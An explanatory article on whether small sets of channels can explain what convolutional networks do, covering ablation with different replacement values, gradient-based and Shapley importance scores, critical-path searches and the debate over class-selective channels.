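# Redundant channels in convolutional networks, and whether a few channels can explain what a network does

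## What is a channel, and what must a set of channels do to explain a network?

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from examples, and people use it mostly to recognise or generate images. Each of its layers takes in a stack of grids of numbers, called channels, and outputs another stack. A colour photograph enters the network as three channels, one each for red, green and blue. Each channel that a layer outputs is the result of applying a single learned filter at every position of the image. After a few layers there are hundreds of channels, and the network learns what each one responds to during training, rather than a person choosing it.

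Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks reach their outputs, often explain a behaviour by pointing to a few channels. For example, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that a network could hardly tell a ski resort from other places without twenty of its channels. Those channels may be the network's ski-resort detector, but the experiment alone doesn't establish this, because channels overlap, can substitute for one another and often respond to several unrelated things.

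### The arithmetic of a channel

At each position p of the image, a layer computes its output channel j in two steps:

zⱼ(p) = bⱼ + Σₖ Σᵤ wⱼₖ(u) · xₖ(p + u)

aⱼ(p) = max(0, zⱼ(p))

Here xₖ is input channel k, and u runs over the positions in the filter's window (nine of them for a 3×3 filter). The weights wⱼₖ(u) and the bias bⱼ, a constant, are learned. The first line is the convolution formula from the *Conv2d* page of the software library PyTorch, in slightly different notation. The second line is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The result, aⱼ(p), is the channel's activation at p.

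The online textbook chapter *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* works through a small example with two input channels, each a 3×3 grid. Row by row, the first holds the numbers 0 to 8 and the second 1 to 9. The filter has a 2×2 window, with weights 0, 1, 2, 3 for the first input channel and 1, 2, 3, 4 for the second. In the top left corner, the first input channel contributes 0·0 + 1·1 + 2·3 + 3·4 = 19, the second contributes 1·1 + 2·2 + 3·4 + 4·5 = 37, and the sum is 56. Sliding the window over the other three positions gives 72, 104 and 120. The textbook leaves out the bias and the ReLU. With a bias of −60, for example, the four values become −4, 12, 44 and 60, and the ReLU turns the first into 0, so the output channel is inactive in that corner and active elsewhere.

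The chapter then adds two more filters, made by raising every weight by 1 and by 2. Their outputs are 76, 100, 148, 172 and 96, 128, 192, 224, respectively. Each value in the third filter's output is twice the second filter's value minus the first's, so the third filter adds no information. This is a simple example of the redundancy that makes channel-level explanations hard to trust.

Channels go by several names. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) calls them feature maps, Bau and colleagues call them units, and *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) treats them as "single directions". That last name needs some explanation. A direction is a weighted combination of the channels of a layer, Σⱼ vⱼaⱼ(p), and a single channel is the special case in which only one weight is not zero. The next layer computes nothing but such combinations before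 it adds its bias and applies its ReLU, so it has no particular need for a feature to sit in one channel. The textbook chapter makes the same point about edges: what detects an edge may be some direction in channel space and no single channel. (The ReLU does act on each channel separately, which is one reason to think that single channels might be special after all.)

### Backbones, ablation and fine-tuning

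The backbone is the stack of convolutional layers that turns an image into features. The layers after it turn those features into an answer to a particular task. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, whose backbone has 13 convolutional layers. The number of channels per layer starts at 64 and doubles in stages to 512, for a total of 4,224 across the 13 layers. Each of the 512 channels in the last layer has its own 4,608 weights, nine for each channel in the layer below. Three fully connected layers after the backbone produce the class scores.

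ResNet-50, from *Deep Residual Learning* (2016), ends with 2,048 channels on a 7×7 grid. The network averages each channel over the grid and passes the 2,048 averages to one layer with 1,000 outputs, one per class. Batch normalisation rescales each channel between the convolution and the ReLU.

Because the backbone is separate from the output layers, people reuse it. *Inference of Recyclable Objects with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) takes ResNet-50 and replaces its 1,000-output layer with new layers that end in three outputs. Further training, called fine-tuning, then adapts the changed network to its new task.

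Most of the evidence about channels comes from ablation, in which an experimenter replaces a channel's activation with a fixed or uninformative value, often zero, and measures how the network's output changes. The idea comes from neuroscience. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that silencing one neuron at a time is technically difficult in a brain, but in an artificial network an experimenter can silence any neuron and record how all the others respond.

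Fine-tuning a network after ablation changes what the experiment tests. Bau and colleagues did no retraining, so their experiment tests whether the original network uses the removed channels to perform a task. With fine-tuning, the remaining channels can learn to do what the removed ones did. The experiment then shows only whether some network without those channels could perform the task, which is much weaker evidence about the original.

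### The claim, and five tests for it

A channel-level explanation has the form "the set S of channels in layer L explains behaviour B". Bau and colleagues studied a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. In the ski-resort case, L is that network's last convolutional layer, B is telling ski resorts from everything else, and S is the 20 channels, out of 512, whose individual removal hurts B most. People want such sets to be small because a person can look through the images that activate 20 channels, and a program can monitor those channels while the network runs. Small sets can also be used to edit a network's output. When Bau and colleagues switched off 20 channels in a network that generates pictures of churches, they removed more than half of the tree area from its pictures and left the buildings intact.

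What should S have to do to earn the word "explains"? Five requirements seem reasonable.

A set of channels S is necessary for a behavior B if B fails when S is removed. Bau and colleagues found that removing the four most important channels lowered ski-resort accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. They ranked the channels on training images and measured the damage on held-out ones, which guards against picking channels that matter only for the images used to rank them.

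S is *sufficient* for B if B survives when every other channel in S's layer is switched off. With the other 492 channels switched off, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7%. This is a weak form of sufficiency, since every other layer stays intact. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model that generates proteins, uses a stricter test that switches off every component outside the proposed set.

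*Specificity* means that removing S damages B and little else. Testing for it requires checking each class separately, because an average over all 365 classes can hide large losses in a few. Removing the 20 channels lowered overall accuracy only from 53.3% to 52.6%, but the complete loss of nearly five average classes would produce the same 0.7-point drop. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) contains a real case of this kind, in which removing one channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4% but badly damaged the recognition of classes in which beds matter.

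The *content* requirement is that someone can describe what the channels in S respond to, and that the description predicts what they will do on new cases. In the same VGG-16, channel 150 of the last layer appeared to detect airplanes, although no training image was labelled "airplane". Bau and colleagues then tested it on ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled photographs. A simple threshold on the channel's strongest activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The description is imperfect, but it could be tested on new photographs and was mostly right.

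The set must be *unique*, meaning that no other set does as well and that the same set comes out when the data or the selection method changes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) give an example where uniqueness fails in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "one or the other but not both", and found 85 parts of it that could each do the job alone.

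### Why one pass does not carry over to the next

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why necessity and sufficiency are different properties. The guide is about language models and copying activations from one run into another, but its logic also applies to channels. Suppose channels A and B are each either 0 or 1, and a channel in the next layer adds them and is active when the sum plus its bias is above zero. With a bias of −1.5, it is active only when A and B are both 1. A is then necessary, because removing it silences the next channel, but not sufficient, because A alone can't activate it. With a bias of −0.5, either A or B is enough. A is now sufficient but not necessary, because removing it when both are 1 lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5, which is still above zero. The weights are the same in both cases and only the next channel's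 bias differs, so studying A alone can't show whether it is necessary or sufficient.

An ablation study that tests only for necessary channels therefore tends to miss or underrate channels that have a substitute. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this in language models, where some components take over when others fail. In one study they cite, the substitutes compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only the remaining 30%.

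A set can pass both tests and still be uninteresting. The whole layer passes both for every behaviour the network has, since removing all 512 channels breaks everything and keeping them all leaves everything working. Specificity rules out sets like this, as well as smaller sets that include a few channels on which every class depends. A set that passes doesn't have to be the smallest one that does, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers who isolate part of a network in this way typically don't claim that it is.

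Removing a channel can damage a network's answers even if the channel doesn't hold the information behind them. This distinction is the easiest to overlook, and a recent experiment on a small language model shows how much damage and content can differ. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) selected 12 neurons whose removal hurt the model's answers to questions about capital cities. (A neuron here corresponds to a channel in a convolutional network.) Setting the 12 to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had practically no effect. The damage carried over to rephrased questions and to new ones. By the usual standards, these results would suggest that the 12 neurons store knowledge about capitals.

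Then Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with the values that the same neurons take on *other* capital questions, and this had almost no effect. The neurons hardly varied from question to question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53, and there was no sign that they held anything specific to Paris. The formula for a channel shows how this can happen. An activation that never changes, multiplied by a weight, adds a constant to the next layer's sum, just as a bias does. Setting it to zero shifts every later sum, which can do a lot of harm without removing any information about the input. The study is a single-author preprint on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how common such neurons are in image networks, but one case is enough for a counterexample.

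A channel can respond to something specific without being necessary to the network. For example, a channel may respond reliably to airplanes, even in new photographs, but later layers may give it so little weight that removing it doesn't change any of the network's answers.

A set can pass every other test and still not be unique, because another set may work just as well. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying 12 activations from the first step alone ("which country?") pushed the model towards France and away from Paris. This worked for 28 combinations of model and question. In 17 of them, the 12 neurons contained two smaller sets, with no neurons in common, that each had this effect on its own, so it is true but arbitrary to say that "these 12 neurons" are responsible.

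A set of channels should also stay the same when the data or the method of analysis changes. Recent evidence is mixed on how much it matters when this fails. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the input data, with the task held fixed, led the search to different parts of a language model, but that these parts were interchangeable in function. If that is the general pattern, unstable sets are a fairly minor problem, since each is a partial view of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis within limits that a reasonable researcher could defend, and found that the resulting parts were not interchangeable. This is a more serious problem, because the explanation then depends on who did the analysis.

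An explanation may still be useful without passing all five tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls for evidence that restoring the activations restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, that a simpler replacement preserves it, and that the effect holds on new examples. It does not list uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation good enough for prediction and control need not be the only one. Whether uniqueness matters probably depends on the use. Someone editing trees out of a picture has little reason to care whether another set of channels would also have worked. It matters much more when monitoring a set of channels for signs of a behaviour, because the behaviour could run through the other set and go undetected.

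## How are critical channels found?

Explaining a behaviour with a small set of channels requires choosing the set, and there are too many combinations to try them all. VGG-16 has almost nine million pairs of channels alone. Researchers therefore score each channel by its importance to some output F and keep the highest-scoring ones. F may be the network's score for one class on one image, or its accuracy over many images. Scoring methods define importance differently, and the same channel can be important by one measure and unimportant by another.

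### Removing channels

The simplest score is the drop in F when one channel is missing:

sⱼ = F(all channels) − F(channel j replaced by r)

Here r is whatever value replaces the channel's activation. Computing the score takes one extra run of the network per channel and image. Bau and colleagues ranked their ski-resort channels this way.

A single-removal score measures the effect of removing one channel from an otherwise intact network. In cumulative ablation, the experimenter removes more and more channels and plots accuracy against the number removed. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* did this in ten different random orders. Random removal shows how much a network relies on its channels in general, but to find particular channels, the experimenter has to remove them in order of some score, as in the ski-resort experiment.

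A fixed order has a weakness, though. Once a channel is gone, the score of any channel that can stand in for it jumps. Greedy ablation allows for this by scoring again after every removal. The experimenter scores all remaining channels, removes the least important one, scores the rest again, and stops when the output changes too much. With exact scores, going through VGG-16 one channel at a time would take about 8.9 million runs per image, so in practice people remove channels in batches or use a cheaper score. (Engineers who prune networks to make them faster use much the same loop, often with fine-tuning in between.)

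### What to put in a removed channel's place

The next layer needs a number from every channel, so the experimenter has to choose r. There are four common choices:

- zero: r = 0
- mean: r = the channel's average activation over many images
- resampled: r = the channel's activation on another image, drawn at random
- optimal: r = the constant that makes the average loss of the ablated network as small as possible

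The last of these comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). None of the four values depends on the input image, so all of them remove the same information, but they do very different amounts of damage. Li and Janson's explanation is that ablation deletes information but can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The new value may look like evidence for a different input, or it may clash with the values of the other channels and produce activations that the later layers never received in training.

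A small example shows how spoofing can account for all of the damage. Suppose two channels always agree: on half of the images h₁ = h₂ = 1, and on the other half both are 0. A later part of the network computes

y = h₁ − 5 · ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

On every real image the difference is 0, so y equals h₁. The second channel carries no information that the first doesn't, so removing it should do no harm. But on an image where h₁ = 1, setting h₂ to zero lowers y from 1 to −4, because the ReLU now receives a positive input. Setting h₂ to its mean, 0.5, lowers y to −1.5. Resampling h₂ leaves y at 1 if the new value is 1 and lowers it to −4 if the new value is 0. Setting h₂ to the constant 1 leaves y unchanged on every image, so optimal ablation gives h₂ a score of zero, which is the right score for measuring what information h₂ contributes.

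No replacement value that is independent of the image can do less damage than the optimal constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average damage of a mixture can't be lower than that of its best member. Any damage beyond that of the optimal constant must therefore be spoofing. Li and Janson measured this excess in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences it had to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage measured by these older methods was spoofing.

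The type of ablation also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from a more careful swap, in which the replacement comes from the same sentence with different names. The correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. They list Bau and colleagues' study among those that use zero, so some of the damage in the ski-resort experiment may also be spoofing. It is hard to guess how much, because GPT-2's components are attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, which are much larger than a channel.

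Zero may be a fairly good value to clamp channels to in a convolutional network. *On the importance of single directions* compared the two simplest values, zero and the channel's mean, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Clamping channels to their mean did significantly more damage than clamping them to zero, whereas in GPT-2-small zero does more damage. By Li and Janson's argument, the extra damage must be spoofing, since both values are equally uninformative about the image.

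The mean may be worse than zero because many channels after a ReLU are at zero on most images. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, defend zero because an activation of zero in such a network means that a feature is absent. Clamping hundreds of these channels to their means, which are small positive numbers that few images produce, gives the next layer faint evidence for every feature at once. The CIFAR-10 experiment did not test this explanation. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, prefer the mean because it keeps the average signal that reaches the next layer unchanged. Neither argument settles which value is better for every network, so it is safer to compare both values in the network at hand.

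There is no formula for the optimal constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same technique, with up to 1,000 steps per component, stopping early when the loss on held-out data no longer improves. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing but can't rule it out, since every possible constant may give the network some false information.

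### Estimating removal from gradients

Removing thousands of channels one at a time is slow, and a gradient can estimate all the results at once. The gradient ∂F/∂aⱼ is the rate at which F changes when channel j's activation changes slightly. If F were a straight line, lowering the activation from aⱼ to zero would change F by exactly the activation times this rate. The first-order Taylor score is the size of that estimate:

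sⱼ = | aⱼ · ∂F/∂aⱼ |

The score of a whole channel is the sum of the products over all positions of the image. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of every channel.

The Taylor estimate fails when F is nonlinear between the current activation and zero. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes two ways this happens. The output can level off, so that its gradient, and therefore the estimate, is zero even though the output depends on the channel. The estimate can also be too large. With y = ReLU(h − 1) and h = 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so the Taylor score is 1.1, eleven times the output.

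*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) uses the gradient alone and averages it over a chosen set of inputs, such as all images of cats, which gives a score for a class and not just for one image. But the score ignores how active the channel is, and Dhamdhere and colleagues show that it can have the wrong sign. If a channel has the value −1 and the output copies it, the gradient is +1, although the channel has lowered the output.

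Their own method adapts integrated gradients, which was originally a way to score pixels. It starts from an uninformative baseline, usually a black image, and brightens it step by step until it becomes the photograph. Call the images along the way x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. The score of channel j is

IGⱼ = Σᵢ ∂F/∂aⱼ(xᵢ) · [aⱼ(xᵢ) − aⱼ(xᵢ₋₁)]

A channel's score is the sum, over all steps, of the change in its activation multiplied by the gradient at that point. With small enough steps, the scores of all channels in a layer sum to F(photograph) − F(black image), because by the chain rule the change in F during each small step is the sum of the contributions through the layer's channels. Because the sum includes the part of the path where F was still changing, a channel gets credit even if F has levelled off by the end.

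Dhamdhere and colleagues call this score conductance. Their formula has a separate term for every pixel, and it was slow enough to compute that they limited their ablation test to 100 images. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje proved that this formula equals the shorter sum above.

Dhamdhere and colleagues ran the 100 images through a GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Removing filters in order of conductance changed the network's answer after 3.7 filters on average, out of several thousand. Removing the ten filters with the most influence, as measured by the averaged gradient, changed the answer for only five of the images. Conductance scores also had a correlation of 0.79 with the damage from removing each filter alone. Activation times gradient had a higher correlation, 0.92, but Dhamdhere and colleagues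 discount the comparison because removing one filter at a time is close to taking a gradient, so the test favours scores that approximate single removal.

They therefore ran a second test without ablation. They picked a few filters with each method, trained a new classifier on those filters alone, and measured how well it distinguished five classes. Over four such tasks, five filters chosen by conductance gave 68.9% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%. Conductance seems better at finding the first few informative filters, although a new classifier can use information that the original network ignores.

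Even when the scores add up for a whole layer, they may not add up for part of it. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They removed the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from the baseline, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. Integrated gradients had almost exactly the same average error as the plain gradient times the difference from the baseline. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes scores backward by fixed rules, had an error 43% smaller in the second convolutional layer and 8% smaller in the first. These errors are a serious limitation for anyone who wants to explain a behaviour with a small set, because they need to know the effect of removing a subset.

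### Averaging over many damaged networks

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to channels, imagine switching on all the channels of a network one after another in random order. Each channel gets credit for the change in performance at the moment when it comes on, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all orderings:

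φⱼ = average of [V(channels before j, together with j) − V(channels before j)]

V is the performance of the network when only the listed channels are on. Ghorbani and Zou use the Shapley value to score each channel because it is the only measure with the following four properties. The channels' values add up to the performance of the full network (if the network with every channel off counts as zero). A channel that never makes a difference gets zero. Two channels that are interchangeable in every combination get equal values. If V is the sum of two performance measures, a channel's value is the sum of its values under each.

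Computing exact Shapley values would require testing every possible subset of channels. Ghorbani and Zou instead switch channels off in randomly sampled orders, stop each run once the network no longer works, and spend most of their samples on channels whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. In a network with 2,976 filters, sampling alone took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. Focusing on the uncertain channels reduced this to below 10,000 for most filters.

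They then scored all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Scoring filters by conductance instead required twice as many removals for a similar drop in accuracy. The high-value filters are clearly necessary, but they fail the test of specificity.

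A Shapley value is negative when a channel makes performance worse, whereas a score that measures only the size of an effect can't distinguish harm from benefit. Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values for the filters of a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces and performs poorly for black women. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9% without retraining.

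A drawback of this averaging is that much of the credit comes from comparisons in networks that already lack many channels, where later layers receive combinations of activations that no photograph would produce. Ghorbani and Zou use the mean as the replacement value, which may reduce this problem, but the CIFAR-10 result suggests that it could also make it worse.

### Two outputs that need opposite explanations

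These scores are easiest to compare in a network small enough to work out by hand. This example has two channels, each with an activation of 1, and two possible outputs. The first output, y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), needs both channels, while the second, y = min(1, h₁ + h₂), needs only one. Both outputs equal 1. The table gives each channel's score, using zero as both the replacement value and the baseline.

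| Score of each channel | ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1): both needed | min(1, h₁ + h₂): either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 1 | 0 |
| Taylor score | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When both channels are needed, removing either one reduces the output from 1 to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, so single removal gives each channel a score of 1. These scores sum to 2, twice the original output. The gradient with respect to each channel and the channel's Taylor score are also 1.

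When either of the two channels is enough, removing one leaves the output at min(1, 1) = 1, so single removal gives each channel a score of 0. The gradient also gives each a score of 0, because the channels sum to 2 and the output is capped at 1, so a slight change in either has no effect. Both methods therefore rate the two channels as unimportant, although removing both would reduce the output to 0.

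Integrated gradients raises both channels together from 0 to 1. If the output needs both channels, it stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises with a gradient of 1 for each channel. If it needs only one, it rises with the same gradients during the first half and then stays level. Each channel therefore gets 0.5 in both cases. Shapley values average a channel's contribution over the orders in which the channels can be turned on. When both channels are needed, the second one turned on gets all the credit, and when either is enough, the first one does. Each channel comes first in half of the orderings, so its Shapley value is also 0.5 in both cases.

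Removing one channel at a time misses channels that can substitute for each other, while integrated gradients and Shapley values find them. But these methods' scores are averages, and a score of 0.5 doesn't show whether a channel is necessary, because the behaviour could either fail or continue unchanged without it.

Removing the two channels together distinguishes the cases. The joint damage is 1 for both outputs, which is less than the sum of the single scores when both channels are needed (2) and more than the sum when either is enough (0). However, testing every pair in VGG-16 would take almost nine million runs per image and would still miss groups of three, because if any one of three channels is enough, removing two of them does no damage. When either of two channels is enough, greedy ablation would find a sufficient set, because after it removes one channel, the other scores 1 and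 stays. Which one it keeps depends only on how it breaks the tie, so several equally good sets can arise this way.

All four methods give the same scores when the output is a weighted sum of the channels, as a class score is in the last layer of ResNet-50. In that case, the output splits exactly into one contribution per channel. The methods disagree because of nonlinear operations between the channels and the output.

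### Searching for a path through the network

All the methods so far score channels first and choose a set afterwards. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, search for the set directly, and do so separately for every image. They multiply each channel by an adjustable number λⱼ, called a gate, and look for the gates that minimise

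−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ · Σⱼ λⱼ, with every λⱼ ≥ 0

Here pᵢ is the probability that the original network gives to class i, and qᵢ is the probability with the gates in place. The first term is small when the two sets of probabilities agree. The second term pushes the gates towards zero, and γ controls how strongly. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.05. All gates start at 1. The method runs 30 steps of gradient descent and keeps the gate values with the lowest loss among those that left the network's top answer unchanged. It doesn't use the correct label, so the gates reproduce the network's mistakes as well. The channels whose gates are above zero form the image's critical path.

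On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, these paths contained on average 13.5% of VGG-16's channels. Wang and colleagues also ran two greedy methods, which repeatedly removed the 2% of weights or channels with the smallest values until the network's answer changed. Both had to keep almost 90% of the weights or channels. To test whether the channels in the paths were necessary, they switched off the 1% of them with the largest gates, or 0.13% of all channels, and the network's accuracy fell by about 34%.

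Wang and colleagues removed channels in every layer at once, so their result is broader evidence of sufficiency than the ski-resort test. But they allowed gates as large as 10 to compensate for the signal lost with the removed channels. The path can therefore contain channels at several times their normal strength, and such a network may reach the right answer in a way the original never did.

Khakzar and colleagues' criticism concerns this last possibility. They argue that a set of channels can reproduce the network's answer without containing the information the answer was based on. Their criticism applies to the general pruning objective of finding the smallest set of channels that leaves the output the same. Wang and colleagues' gates use a softened version of this objective.

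The argument depends on silent channels, whose activation is zero on the image in question. A silent channel contributes nothing to the output, but removing other channels that suppress it through negative weights can make it active. For example, if channel A has activation 2 and channel B in the next layer computes ReLU(2 − 2A), B is silent because 2 − 4 is negative. If the output is A + B, it equals 2, and all of it comes from A. Removing A raises B to 2, so the output is still 2. The set {B} therefore satisfies the pruning objective perfectly, although B contributed nothing when the original network processed the image.

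To show that this can happen on a large scale, Khakzar and colleagues designed a greedy algorithm to keep silent neurons. At each step, it removes the neurons with the lowest Taylor scores but never removes a silent one. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until only 10% of the neurons were left. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been silent in the original network.

This proves that the pruning objective allows meaningless solutions, but not that an ordinary search would find them. For Wang and colleagues' method, whether it does depends on the gates' starting values. When the gates start at 1, as in the original study, only about 8% of the selected neurons had been silent. Random starting values produce paths that match the active neurons much less closely. Khakzar and colleagues accept that starting at 1 explains why the original study found meaningful paths. This is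 reassuring about the study but a bit worrying about the method, since the objective itself doesn't favor meaningful paths.

To see what the paths contain, they also restricted the network to a path and generated an image that would produce the strongest possible response. For an image of figs, the paths from pruning produced something close to noise, again except when the gates started at 1.

They instead rank neurons by contribution and keep the highest, measuring contribution with either the Taylor score or a version of integrated gradients that scales the activations up from zero rather than the input image up from black. Both scores give a silent neuron zero, so these paths pass the test for silent neurons by construction, and passing it is only weak evidence in their favour. The generated images are better evidence, because the contribution-based paths produced recognisable figs even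 with 98% of the neurons excluded.

However, the two scores can differ. In the example with A and B, the Taylor score of A is 2, which matches what happened on the image. If A is the only channel in its layer, integrated gradients from zero give it a score of 0, because the output is 2 with or without A.

The methods also differ in how they treat everything outside the path. Wang and colleagues set those channels to zero and require the network's prediction to stay the same. When Khakzar and colleagues use their paths to find the important pixels, they freeze all other neurons at the values they had on the image. The output on that image is then unchanged whichever path is chosen, so this step can't show that the path is sufficient.

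## Does a channel that responds to one class matter more than the others?

All of these scores depend on the network's output, so computing them takes many runs or at least a gradient. A quicker way to guess which channels matter is to look only at what activates them. If a channel responds to cats and almost nothing else, the network may use it to recognise cats, and removing it may do more harm than removing a channel with no obvious preference. Researchers have argued about whether this is true since 2018, and much of the argument is about what counts as harm.

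### The selectivity index

Class selectivity compares a channel's response to its preferred class with its response to the rest:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀)

A channel's selectivity index is (μ₁ − μ₀)/(μ₁ + μ₀), where μ₁ is its highest class average and μ₀ is its average over all the other classes. Each class average is the channel's activation averaged over all positions of each image, and then over all test images of that class. A channel that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a channel that responds equally to every class and 1 for a channel that responds to only one.

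Morcos, Barrett and colleagues adapted the index from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They point out that it is an imperfect measure of information, since a channel with a little information about every class gets a low score. The index is also a ratio, so it ignores how strongly the channel responds overall. Class averages of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same selectivity of 0.5 as averages of 3 and 1, although with equal weights the weaker channel contributes a hundred times less to the next layer. When there are many classes, a channel can respond to more than one of them and still get a high score. A channel that responds equally to 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and never to the others, has a selectivity of 0.82.

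### Are "cat neurons" special?

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks. One was fully connected and trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The other two were convolutional networks, an 11-layer one trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet.

They first asked how much a network depends on individual channels in general. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on partly or completely shuffled labels. No rule predicts a shuffled label, so a network can only memorise it. They then removed channels in random order and measured accuracy on the training images, since a network can't predict random labels for new images. Accuracy fell from near 100% to chance in every network, but in the memorising networks it fell after fewer removals. They suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen channel is more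 likely to hold something the network needs.

Networks with correct labels differed in the same way. Out of 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst. In another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. (A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.)

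Networks that generalise well rely less on single channels, so it is less obvious that they need highly selective ones. Morcos and colleagues tested this by removing channels one at a time and comparing each channel's selectivity with the resulting increase in the network's loss on test images. The rank correlation was 0.095 on MNIST, which is close to no relation, and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where removing selective channels tended to do less damage than removing others. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Mutual information, which also reflects information about several classes, was generally a poor predictor of the damage too.

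Morcos and Barrett (2018) summed this up in a post for general readers, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, saying that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones. The technical paper goes further and suggests that selective channels may even be harmful. This was speculation, based partly on a correlation: batch normalisation made networks more robust to removals and also made their channels less selective. But if selective channels don't matter, looking for them is a bad way to explain a network.

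### Counting the damage class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed single channels from two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, and recorded the accuracy of each class separately. Removing the bed channel from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

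These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because accuracy averaged over 365 classes can change little even when accuracy on a few classes drops sharply. If removing a channel reduced accuracy on one class to zero and left the others unaffected, overall accuracy would fall by no more than 0.27 points. Removing a channel that helps every class a little can easily cause a larger drop. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective channel tended to reduce overall accuracy less but reduce accuracy on the worst-hit class more.

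This argument works less well for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Losing one class completely would lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, which would be easy to notice. Averaging can therefore explain why selective channels looked unimportant on ImageNet, but not why they mattered less than the others on CIFAR-10.

Zhou and colleagues also removed several channels one after another, choosing at each step the channel whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five channels this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, averaged over all classes, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random channels had almost no effect.

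### Is the worst-hit class a fair measure?

For each channel, Zhou and colleagues picked, out of hundreds of classes, the one with the largest loss. They would have found such a class even if the channel had no special connection to any. They also measured each loss on only 200 images per class for places and 50 per class for ImageNet.

As a rough calculation, suppose that removing a channel only shuffles a few answers at random, so that in every class an image has a 2% chance of losing its correct answer and a 2% chance of gaining one. The true effect on every class is zero, but the worst-hit class would typically appear to lose about 4 percentage points of accuracy with 365 classes of 200 images, and about 10 with 1,000 classes of 50 images. A 10-point loss in one ImageNet class is therefore weak evidence that the channel has anything to do with that class.

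The main results on places seem too large to be due to chance. For chance alone to produce a typical worst loss of 10 points there, removing one channel would have to flip about 12% of the answers in each direction, in every class. Chance should also make some class gain about as much as the worst one loses, but Zhou and colleagues saw only slight gains, in classes with no clear connection to the channel. The losses were in classes one would expect, such as waterfalls, fountains and hot springs when the waterfall channel was removed.

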